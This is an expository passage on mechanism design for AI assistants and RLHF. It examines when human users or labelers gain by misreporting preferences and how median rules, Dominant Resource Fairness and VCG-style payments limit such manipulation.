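People can also mislead an assistant that learns from what they do. In an assistance game, a robot tries to serve a human whose goals it must infer, partly from the human's behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that serves several humans, or principals. Each person first demonstrates what they want, and the robot then acts for the whole group.

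People care about both stages, so a person's utility is $\alpha$ times what they get while demonstrating plus $1-\alpha$ times what they get from the robot afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues adapt Gibbard's theorems to show that the same limits apply when $\alpha$ is small enough. If the robot's method doesn't use chance, everyone has a demonstration that is best whatever the others do only if the robot has two possible courses of action or one person decides. If the method does use chance, the methods that give everyone such a demonstration are again mixtures of rules that depend on one person and rules with two outcomes, under a technical condition on people's strategies.

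The paper also simulates two humans who each show a robot one route through a small grid. The robot infers a single set of goals from both routes. The second human did best by honestly showing the route they preferred when the first human wanted something they both valued. When the first human wanted something the second didn't care about, a misleading route served the second human better.

A larger $\alpha$ makes lying less attractive, because people have to live with the results of their own false demonstrations. If a lie makes someone worse off by $c$ while demonstrating and better off by $g$ afterwards, they benefit from lying only when $(1-\alpha)g > \alpha c$. Someone who has to eat at a restaurant three times to convince the assistant that they love it is less likely to pretend. For a typed complaint, $c$ is almost zero, so most assistants that rely on messages are in the range where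 the impossibility applies.

### Conditions that designers can relax

The theorems rest on several conditions that a real system may not have to meet:

- If people's preferences follow a known pattern, such as liking a temperature less the further it is from their favourite, a median of their requests can be strategyproof.
- If the system can charge people for changing the outcome, in money or something else they value, it can make exaggeration unprofitable.
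- If the same people face many decisions, the system can limit their total influence, so that exaggerating about one decision leaves them with less say over the others.
- If a small gain from lying is acceptable, more rules become available, including a training method by Kim and colleagues that isn't strategyproof but limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.
- If the system has evidence besides people's reports, such as a calendar or a record of past choices, it can check some claims before acting on them.

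Relaxing the fourth condition too little doesn't make an acceptable rule possible. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), earlier work found acceptable rules when the permitted gain shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of voters. If the gain has to shrink faster than $1/n^2$, Gibbard's impossibility result still holds. With 1,000 voters, those rates are roughly a thousandth and a millionth.

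### Does a large population solve the problem?

One user among millions usually has almost no effect on the result, so the theorems may seem to matter only for small groups. Azevedo and Budish (2019) make this idea precise in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*. They call a rule strategyproof in the large if the expected gain from lying falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ once the population is big enough. The expectation assumes that other people's reports are drawn independently from the same distribution, which gives every possible report some chance of occurring. The ordinary definition is stricter because it makes no assumption about how other people report.

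Averaging rules meet this standard when reports have a cap, because each person's effect on the average shrinks as the group grows. If the system adds up scores for separate options, one report matters only when the totals are almost tied. Suppose 1,000 other users each give the maximum score to one of two options and 0 to the other, and are equally likely to favour either. The options tie exactly about 2.5 percent of the time, which falls to 0.08 percent with a million users.

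Without a cap on requests, one person can shift the average however large the group is. In a group of 1,000, a person can raise the average by one degree by adding 1,000 degrees to their request. A developer who fits separate reward scores to each labeler and averages them therefore needs to limit the size of those scores.

Even with a cap, the standard is less reassuring for a shared decision than for the markets it was designed for. A buyer in a huge market can't move the price, but may buy too much or too little if they misstate how much they want, so they have a clear reason to be honest. A thermostat user who requests 30 degrees instead of 24 loses nothing and makes the room very slightly warmer. Honesty is nearly the best choice for that user only because every choice has nearly the same effect, and the distortion when everyone exaggerates is as large as ever.

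The worst-off rule can also meet the standard, but for a bad reason. With two options, a lone false complaint fails if anyone else has given the losing option a 0. If each of 1,000 other users has a 1 percent chance of giving it a 0, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent. Both options then almost certainly have a lowest score of 0, so a lone liar has almost no influence, but the tie-break decides the outcome instead of the users' scores.

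Extreme complaints may be much rarer than that. If each user has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the losing option a 0, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 other users has done so, and a single exaggerated complaint usually works. The definition covers populations large enough that every option almost certainly receives an extreme complaint, but a given system may have far fewer users.

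The standard also considers only one liar at a time, so it misses the coordinated exaggeration that MaxMin-RLHF's groups make possible.

It also doesn't cover open group chats, where people can see what others have reported. Even when voters have only a general idea of others' preferences, a large population doesn't entirely eliminate the gain from misreporting. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* cites a result by Carroll that, for rules that don't use chance, an impossibility returns under this kind of uncertainty if the permitted gain has to shrink faster than $1/n^{3/2}$.

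### A possible lie still has to be found

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that someone could gain by lying in some situation, but not that the situation is common or that the person would recognise it. Mathematicians have since shown that such situations can't be extremely rare when all rankings are equally likely, unless the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate. But people may still fail to recognise them. Few of Kube and Puppe's informed voters used the profitable lie unless they could see the other votes first.

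How much the difficulty of manipulation protects against dishonest reports depends on the rule. Under some ranking rules, a voter needs to know the others' rankings and work out which candidates to move. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* examines this difficulty as a possible defence. When an assistant adds up scores, users have little to work out, because they can safely exaggerate by using both ends of the scale without knowing what others reported.

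## Which rules remove the gain from exaggeration without charging users?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people might have any preferences. Designers often know more about users' preferences, and some rules use this knowledge to make honesty the best choice, or nearly so, without payments or credits. Other rules make people bear some consequence of what they report. All of these rules give something up, most often the ability to respond to how strongly people feel.

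### The middle request

Suppose the office assistant sets the thermostat to the median of the five requests instead of their average. The five people want 18, 19, 21, 23 and 24 degrees, so honest requests give 21. The table shows what the woman who wants 24 can achieve by changing her request.

| Her request | All five requests in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (honest) | 18, 19, 21, 23, 24 | 21 |
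| 30 | 18, 19, 21, 23, 30 | 21 |
| 20 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 23 | 20 |
| 0 | 0, 18, 19, 21, 23 | 19 |

Her honest request is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing. She can change the result only by requesting less than 21, which makes the room colder. Similarly, the people who want 18 and 19 could only make the room warmer by changing their requests, and the person who wants 21 already has it. Groups can't gain either, because to raise the median, someone who wants 21 or less would have to request more, and that person would end up worse off.

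The ends of the scale no longer affect the result, as they did when everyone exaggerated under averaging. Careless answers and sabotage also do less damage. If one person types 0, the room cools to no lower than 19, whereas under averaging a 0 from the woman who wants 24 would bring it down to 16.2.

Like the prediction for averaging, all this assumes that people like a temperature less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call such preferences single-peaked. The assumption allows people to mind cold more than heat. It fails if the woman who wants 24 would rather have 19 than 21, because she can wear a jumper at 19 but at 21 is too warm with one and too cold without. She could then get 19 instead of 21 by requesting 0.

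The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel, and it may not reflect a large minority's preferences at all. If 51 people want 24 degrees and 49 want 10, the median rule sets the room to 24.

### Adding fixed votes

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules share this resistance to lying. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) summarises his theorem, which covers rules that ask only for each person's favourite, treat everyone alike and never choose an outcome that everyone would agree to change. If preferences are single-peaked, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it has the form

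$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \text{median}(x_1, \dots, x_n, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the reported favourites, and $a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}$ are fixed votes that the designer chooses before anyone reports. The fixed votes don't react to what people say, so the argument about the middle request still applies. With five people, the designer chooses four of them:

| Fixed votes | Result for the five wishes | What the rule does |
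|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 30, 30 | 21 | Picks the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 30 | 19 | Picks the second-lowest request |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 18 | Picks the lowest request |
| 6, 12, 18, 24 | 19 | Gives minorities at the extremes some influence |

Four fixed votes at 0 let any one person hold the temperature down. That would be harsh for a thermostat but might suit the volume of music in a shared office, where too much noise does more harm than too little. The rule works like a worst-off rule for people on one side of the scale, and nobody can gain by exaggerating. The office gets the lowest volume anyone asks for, and people who want it louder can't raise it.

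The evenly spaced votes in the last row are the ones used to predict where exaggeration would end up under averaging. Jennings and colleagues prove that these votes give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that if everyone wants one end of the scale or the other, the result reflects how many want each. If two of the five want 30 degrees and three want 0, this rule gives 12, as an average would, while the ordinary median gives 0. They also prove that this rule is the best strategyproof rule on average if every favourite is equally likely and designers penalise large gaps between the result and people's favourites more than small ones (using the $L_2$ distance).

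A designer who currently averages requests therefore has good reason to switch to this rule. The room ends up where strategic users would have pushed it anyway, but honest users no longer lose out to them, and the assistant gets an accurate record of what people want. Strength of feeling still has no effect. Jennings and colleagues show that under any strategyproof rule of this kind, replacing every request below the result with the lowest possible number, and every request above it with the highest, would not change the result.

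### Decisions with several linked parts

When a decision has more than one dimension, an assistant could take the median of each one separately, which is called the coordinate-wise median. This rule remains strategyproof if moving the outcome towards a person's favourite on one dimension always helps that person, whatever the outcome on the others. According to *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), Kim and Roush showed in 1984 that, for two dimensions, the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and respond smoothly to reports are coordinate-wise medians, with or without fixed votes.

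But what people want on one dimension often depends on the outcome on another. Suppose three people choose how long and how technical a shared chatbot's answers should be, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Ben wants long, technical answers, but if they have to be short, he wants them simple.

| | Length | Technicality |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, honest | 8 | 8 |
| Chloe | 2 | 9 |
| Median, Ben honest | 2 | 8 |
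| Median, Ben reports 2 for technicality | 2 | 2 |

Ben can't stand answers that are both short and highly technical, but he gets them if he is honest. He can get short, simple ones instead by claiming to want simple answers. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) identifies which sets of preferences let designers split a strategyproof rule into one rule per dimension. The condition is somewhat looser than single-peakedness because it lets people rank options more freely between two thresholds on each dimension, but it doesn't allow every kind of link between dimensions.

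Even when everyone reports honestly, taking the median separately on each topic can produce a result nobody wants. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* gives the example of three people whose favourites are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If each number is the share of a team newsletter given to one topic, each person wants only their own topic covered. The median for every topic is 0, so the newsletter is empty.

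In the same case, a group can gain although no individual can. If the first two people agree to vote for each other's topics, the newsletter covers both. Each benefits if they care more about including their own topic than about leaving out the other person's.

### Training a model on the median labeler

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a coordinate-wise median in a training method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed choices most probable. Suppose $k$ labelers each compare $n$ pairs of answers, and every answer has $d$ known features, such as thoroughness and friendliness. Labeler $i$ has a true weight for each feature, and the list of these weights is $\theta_i^*$. Their utility from a trained model $\pi$ is $\theta_i^* \cdot z_\pi$, the weighted sum of the model's average features $z_\pi$. The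 method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from their $n$ choices.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights the labeler could plausibly have. Its radius is roughly $\sqrt{(d + \log(k/\delta))/n}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing someone's reported weights. The set is widest in directions that the comparisons barely tested.
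3. Pick one list of weights from each confidence set and take the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick produces a set $\mathscr{C}$ of plausible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the least favourable median in $\mathscr{C}$, and choose the model with the highest score:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\theta \in \mathscr{C}} \theta \cdot z_\pi$$

The last step, which is the pessimistic part, keeps the method from favouring a model because of a feature whose value is uncertain given the data.

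Suppose there is enough data to estimate everyone's weights exactly, and labeler 1 exaggerates a mild dislike of friendliness by reporting −6 instead of −1:

| | Thoroughness | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 3 | −1 |
| Labeler 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Labeler 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Average, all honest | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Median, all honest | 2 | 1 |
| Average after the exaggeration | 1.3 | −1 |
| Median after the exaggeration | 2 | 1 |

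Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that developers can vary each feature independently. The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if its combined weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. Averaging the weights would therefore make the model unfriendly after labeler 1 exaggerates, but taking the median keeps it friendly. With an odd number of labelers, the median has the same sign as most labelers' weights, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Labelers in the minority can't change the sign by exaggerating, and those in the majority already get the sign they want.

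### What the guarantees are worth

With limited data, labelers can still gain a little by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$'s gain is at most

$$c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs shown to the labeler leave untested some feature that a trained model might have. Labelers can't affect it, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on which answers they pick. Ignoring the constant, the logarithm and $\kappa_i$, the gain is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

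Some gain remains because honest choices are partly random. A labeler who slightly prefers friendly answers might happen to pick enough unfriendly ones that the system infers the opposite preference. Exaggerating the preference makes this error less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategy that is best for a labeler whatever the others do may misstate the strength of the labeler's preferences but never their direction. The paper's guarantee for the group's welfare is the same whether labelers exaggerate in this way or report honestly.

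That guarantee limits how far average utility falls below the best achievable level. With the same probability, the loss is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\,\kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best model. The first term, of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, is the cost of using a median instead of an average. The second, of order $k\sqrt{d/n}$, comes from errors in the estimates. It grows with the number of labelers because an error in any one estimate can shift the median.

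If we ignore constants, logarithms and coverage, the second term is as small as the first only when $n = k^3$. With 100 labelers, each would have to make a million comparisons. This is an upper limit on the loss, so the method could do much better in practice, but the guarantee is weak with realistic amounts of data.

The first term also has a problem, because the proof assumes that the median of the labelers' weights approaches the average as more labelers join. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60 percent of labelers give friendliness a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent give it −1. The median stays at 0.1 however many join, while the average is −0.34. If friendliness can range from −1 to 1, the method sets it to 1, and average utility is −0.34 when it could have been 0.34. The guarantee therefore fails when a minority has strong feelings,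 which is when designers would most want it.

The assumption that features vary independently is also strong, since it requires that for any mix of feature levels within their ranges, some model has exactly that mix on average. Earlier examples included a balanced model, with 1/2 for both thoroughness and friendliness, and a thorough model, with 3/4 for thoroughness and 0 for friendliness. Under the assumption, developers could also train a model with 3/4 for thoroughness and 1/2 for friendliness, which would remove most of the conflict. In practice, increasing one feature often reduces another, as with thoroughness and brevity.

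Without the assumption, a labeler can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose only the balanced and the thorough model are possible, and three labelers weight thoroughness and friendliness at (5, 2), (1, 3) and (10, 3). The medians are 5 and 3, so the balanced model wins by 4 points to 3.75. If the first labeler reports 10 for thoroughness instead of 5, the medians become 10 and 3, and the thorough model wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The first labeler's true utility rises from 3.5 to 3.75.

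This assumption lets the method avoid the $1/k$ limit on strategyproof training, which applies when developers can't make any assumption of this kind. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their guarantees to multi-step tasks, but leave rewards that aren't simple weighted sums to future work.

### Sharing processors and memory

A worst-off rule invites exaggeration when it compares how satisfied people claim to be, but it can be strategyproof when it compares something measurable, such as each user's share of a computer. With one resource, the usual method is to split it equally and pass any share a user doesn't need to the others. If three users share a set of processors and one needs only 20 percent of them, the other two get 40 percent each. Any extra processors users get by overstating their needs are ones they can't use.

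Most computing jobs need several resources at once. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule that extends equal sharing to these jobs. A user's dominant resource is the one their task needs most of, measured as a fraction of the total supply. The rule gives all users the same share of their dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

The standard example has 9 processors, 18 GB of memory and two users, who can run any number of tasks, including fractions:

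| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs per task | 1 processor, 4 GB | 3 processors, 1 GB |
| Fraction of all processors per task | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Fraction of all memory per task | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Dominant resource | Memory | Processors |
| Tasks the rule allows | 3 | 2 |
| Allocation | 3 processors, 12 GB | 6 processors, 2 GB |
| Share of dominant resource | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If user 1 runs $y$ tasks and user 2 runs $z$, equal dominant shares mean $2y/9 = z/3$, so $y = 1.5z$. Processors run out first, when $y + 3z = 9$, which gives $z = 2$ and $y = 3$. Neither user can use the remaining 4 GB of memory without more processors.

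If user 1 claims to need 8 GB per task, the rule gives them 14.4 GB but only 1.8 processors, enough for 1.8 tasks instead of 3. If they instead claim to need 2 processors per task, they get 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for only 2.25 tasks.

*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives a short proof that no user can gain by lying when everyone needs some of every resource. If a lie doesn't raise the common share, the liar gets no more of the resource they need most, so they can't run more tasks. If it does, everyone else gets more of every resource. At least one resource was already fully used when everyone was honest, so less of it is left for the liar. The paper extends the result to users who don't need every resource, and also proves that if several users lie together, at least one of them doesn't gain.

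Dominant resource fairness doesn't depend on demands being hard to fake. In a talk on the method, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80 percent of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. Under the rule, users could still inflate their measured consumption this way, but they would gain nothing from it.

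The talk also shows that a competitive market doesn't have this protection. If both users start with half of each resource and trade, user 2 ends up with 55 percent of the processors, but can get 60 percent by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1. This is the reverse of the result for people dividing rooms, where the egalitarian rule was easier to exploit. The results differ because dominant resource fairness doesn't depend on how much a share is worth to anyone.

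Volcano, a scheduler for computer clusters, already offers the rule for workloads in which some jobs mainly need processors, others memory and others the graphics chips used for AI. But the rule depends on users needing resources in fixed proportions. It also can't choose a restaurant for a group, because that choice can't be divided into shares. And it gives the same dominant share to someone with an emergency as to someone running a hobby project.

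Total utility can also be lower. Suppose each of $m$ resources has one specialist who needs only that resource, and a large crowd of other users needs all the resources equally. Giving the specialists everything would produce a total utility of $m$, if a user's utility is the fraction of their dominant resource they can use. Dominant resource fairness produces a total close to 1, because it gives most of every resource to the crowd. Parkes and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule can fall this far short when there are enough users.

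They also show that when a task is worth nothing without all its resources, no strategyproof rule can both avoid waste and leave every user at least as well off as an equal split would.

### Learning from work that people also do for themselves

In a second paper on assistance games, Fickinger and colleagues look for situations where people would reveal their preferences honestly under any rule. They call a mechanism collegial if people get enough of their rewards from their own work, not just from what the robot does after watching them. The number $\beta$ measures how much a person's own work matters to them relative to the robot's, and equals $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ in the first paper's notation.

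Take the simplest case, where the person and the robot each make a single choice. Let $M$ be the most that any option is worth to anyone, and $\gamma$ the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. People who don't choose their favourite lose at least $\beta\gamma$ from their own work, and they can't gain more than $M$ from the robot. Honesty is therefore best for everyone if

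$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}$$

The condition works for any aggregation rule, including averaging and worst-off rules, and doesn't require single-peaked preferences, but it can be hard to meet. Suppose an assistant watches where colleagues have lunch, counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote, and books the team dinner at the most popular place. Chloe values restaurant X at 10, Y at 8 and Z at 0. If the others are split between Y and Z, she may want to appear to prefer Y to avoid dinner at Z. She would then have to eat at Y for at least half her lunches, losing 2 points each time. After ten lunches she would have lost at least 10 points, as much as any dinner could be worth to her.

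For voting of this kind, Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is best if the number of rounds exceeds $2C/\varepsilon$. Here $C$ is an upper limit on the value of any option, and $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on the difference in value between a person's two best options. If Chloe valued Y at 9.9 instead of 8, the assistant would need to watch more than 200 lunches for this guarantee to apply.

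A smaller $\beta$ still helps. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a vote among three people and three options, where each person's utilities add up to 1 and the system breaks ties at random. A person can gain by lying only when the other two vote for that person's second and third choices, one each. An honest vote then causes a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, so voting for the second choice instead helps if it is worth more than 1/3. This is true for a third of all possible preferences. If voters' own choices matter to them as much as the group's ($\beta = 1$), the proportion falls to a ninth, because switching also loses them the difference in value between their first and second choices.

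In a simulation of two people guiding a robot through a grid, the strategic person became honest only when $\beta$ was above about 100, and total welfare then rose significantly. This condition suits an assistant that watches a team's members do their own work for months and then does an occasional task for them, but not one that does most of the work itself.

Honest behaviour also reveals less than an honest score would. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person ever chooses it. To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot work with each person in turn but reward them for any given option only once. Since people prefer to be rewarded sooner, they choose options in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking.

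An option earns $1/t$ points each time someone picks it in round $t$. About half the time, the robot chooses among all options with equal probability. Otherwise, it chooses each option with probability proportional to its points. With $m$ options, the best possible total is at most of order $\sqrt{m \log m}$ times the expected total, however the preferences are distributed. That limit doesn't grow with the number of people, but the robot sees only rankings, so it can't tell a mild second choice from a strong one.

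## Can charging for influence, in money or credits, keep reports honest?

Median rules stop exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. A system that charges people for influence can take strength of feeling into account without rewarding exaggeration. The impossibility theorems for rules without payments don't apply to such a system, because they assume that people care only about which option wins. Charging money can make honesty everyone's best choice, but it gives poorer users less say. Credits that nobody can buy avoid this problem, although they keep reports only roughly honest and can't show whose need is greater.

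### Paying for what others lose

An assistant has to choose between options X and Y for three people. Y is worth $5 more than X to A, while X is worth $3 more than Y to B and $1 more to C, so Y wins by $5 to $4. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays the amount by which their report leaves the others worse off. Without A's report, X would have won, and B and C together would have been $4 better off. A therefore pays $4 and is still $1 better off than with X. B and C pay nothing, because Y would still have won if either of them had not reported.

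| A's true gain from Y | A reports | Winner | A pays | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Y | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Y | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | X | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | X | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | Y | 4 | −1 |

A's report affects only whether Y wins. The price A pays depends on what B and C report, so A can't lower it. If Y is worth only $3 to A, exaggerating to make Y win leaves A $1 worse off.

*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026), which applies VCG to planning within a company's supply chain, gives the general formula. Let $r_j$ be person $j$'s reported utilities and $x^*$ the option with the highest reported total. Person $i$ pays

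$$t_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x^*)$$

If we subtract this from the person's true utility, they end up with

$$u_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x^*) - \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x)$$

Person $i$'s report cannot change the last term. The first two terms add up to the total that the rule maximises when $i$ is honest, so an honest report gets $i$ the best result available, whatever the others report.

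The same payment would have stopped Chloe, who gave 8 a.m. a 0 instead of a 4 to move a weekly call to 5 p.m. If each point is worth a dollar, the move costs Ana $6 and Ben $1, so Chloe would have to pay $7 for a change worth $4 to her.

### Who gets the money, and who can avoid paying

Giving A's $4 to B and C to compensate them for losing would give them a reason to exaggerate. If they split it equally, B could claim that X is worth $3.90 more than Y, instead of $3. Y would still win, but A would pay $4.90, and B's half would rise from $2 to $2.45. The money therefore has to go to someone who can't change the amount by misreporting, such as the company that runs the assistant, but that company would then earn more when its users disagree.

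Users can also manipulate VCG by coordinating their reports. If B and C each claim that X is worth $6 more, X wins by 12 to 5. Neither pays anything, because X would still have won by 6 to 5 if either had been absent. B could do this alone by opening a second account, so VCG also depends on the system's ability to detect fake accounts.

Even when everyone is honest, VCG compares amounts of money, not utilities. Suppose an early meeting would hurt a nurse three times as much as a later one would hurt her well-paid colleague, but each dollar matters five times as much to her. She would offer 60 cents for every dollar her colleague offers, and lose. If she did win, she would have to pay the dollar value of her colleague's loss to avoid her own greater loss.

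### Charging groups that share a trained model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a provider that trains one language model for several groups, such as a company's departments or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible answers. The provider then trains the model $\theta$ that maximises

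$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta)$$

where $w_i$ is a group's reported size, $v_i(\theta)$ is the average score its reward model gives to the model's answers, and $D(\theta)$ is the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Without payments, honesty is a poor strategy under these rules. Sun and colleagues prove this for any group that sees at least some value in every answer but likes some more than others. Whatever the other groups report, such a group always does better by understating the value of its least favourite answer, which makes the trained model less likely to give it. The proof assumes that the model always has some chance of giving every answer. If a group's least favourite answer is already worth 0 to it, the group can't understate that value, but the paper shows that some other lie will usually help.

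In standard RLHF, labelers can also gain by pretending to have stronger preferences than they do. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when the model chooses answers probabilistically, labelers almost always gain more by exaggerating more.

Sun and colleagues restore honesty with an affine maximiser payment, which extends VCG to include the drift penalty:

$$p_i = \max_\theta \Big[\sum_{j \ne i} w_j v_j(\theta) - D(\theta)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{j \ne i} w_j v_j(\theta^*) - D(\theta^*)\Big]$$

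Here $\theta^*$ is the model trained on everyone's reports. The formula treats the penalty as an extra participant whose preferences the provider already knows. Each group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly. For common penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty best for each group can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect.

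The experiments used Llama-2 7B, an older open model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Sun and colleagues trained a model for each goal, blended the two in different proportions and calculated which blend each set of reports would select. A group could get a model it liked better by inflating its size or by claiming to dislike what the other group wanted. With payments included, honest reporting gave the highest utility in every case.

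Another simulation, based on published training results, has three groups of sizes 4, 5 and 3 that want helpful, harmless and funny answers, respectively. The table shows what happens when the first group overstates its size.

| Size the first group reports | Value it gets | Payment | Utility | Total for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
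| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

In each row, the group's utility is the total minus 6.51, which is what the others would have had without the group, so the group can gain only by raising the total. These are calculations, and no real group had to work out whether lying would benefit it.

Computing the payments takes a lot of computation because the provider needs an extra training run for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing versions of the model saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early. Stopping early preserves the guarantee but may leave the provider owing a group money. Small errors in the reward models matter less, because a group can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by lying about its preferences if no score is off by more than $\epsilon$.

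### When the system can't find the best option or ask for prices

VCG guarantees honesty only if the system finds the option with the highest total value. If its search might miss that option, a false report could steer it towards one the liar prefers, even after paying. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, address this problem for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's reply, where checking every possible reply is impractical. Their mechanism generates a limited number of replies and picks one at random, favouring those with a higher total value. The payments are designed for this procedure, so honesty is an advertiser's best strategy on average, however few replies are generated. In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers, 20 replies were enough to get close to the estimated optimum.

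An advertiser who doesn't bid may still be harmed by the reply, whereas people who don't bid in an ordinary auction neither gain nor lose. Users of a shared assistant would be in the same position as the advertiser, since someone who can't afford to bid would still have to attend a meeting the assistant schedules.

People may also struggle to put a price on their preferences. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, instead ask people to choose between pairs of options, estimate their costs from the answers and calculate VCG payments from the estimates. Their test case is households that can shift their electricity use. With $K$ questions per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the same rate as when developers train a model on the median labeler. The method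 assumes the planner knows how consistently each person answers. Otherwise, the planner could mistake someone who answers consistently for someone with strong preferences and charge them accordingly.

Users may eventually have AI agents make these reports for them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines VCG-style payments with audits for agents that compete for scarce slots by claiming to be relevant. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG can fail for language-model agents because changing an agent's prompt may change how it ranks the options. VCG payments encourage agents to report a fixed set of preferences honestly, and a language-model agent may not have one.

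### Paying labelers for accuracy

Labelers expect to be paid, so a developer can offer them bonuses instead of charging them. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people each judged nine pairs of answers. Two of the nine were check questions with known answers, and people earned a bonus if they got both right. Those who passed were also more accurate on the other seven. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that such checks aren't feasible with ordinary anonymous users.

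A platform can also reward accurate reports with influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider people who report on things like traffic, which the platform can later check against road sensors. The platform gives people whose reports were accurate more weight in future rounds. Hao and Duan prove that this makes honesty the best strategy.

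These methods reward correct answers, but there is no correct answer to how much Chloe dislikes mornings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction as a way to elicit subjective answers. It pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, proposes a version for pairwise comparisons that is meant to reward both effort and honesty, but they had yet to prove that it works. A labeler who cares about the finished model also has a reason to lie in order to influence it, so any bonus for honesty has to be worth more to them than the influence they give up.

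### No price makes a worst-off rule honest

VCG aligns each person's interests with the group's total welfare, so it doesn't suit a rule that ignores that total. Sun and colleagues note that their payments don't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group. A small example shows that no other payments would work either for a rule that protects the person with the lowest score.

Suppose the other users' lowest scores are 6 for X and 5 for Y, and a point is worth a dollar to everyone.

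| | Score for X | Score for Y | Lowest for X | Lowest for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Y |
| Eli, in Dana's place | 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 | X |

Eli would gain 4 points from having Y instead of X, and Dana would gain 2, but the rule gives Y to Dana because she is worse off. To stop Eli from copying Dana's scores, Y has to cost at least $4 more than X. At that price, Dana would rather copy Eli's scores and have X. Charging can show who would pay more for a change, but the worst-off rule sometimes has to favour the person who would pay less.

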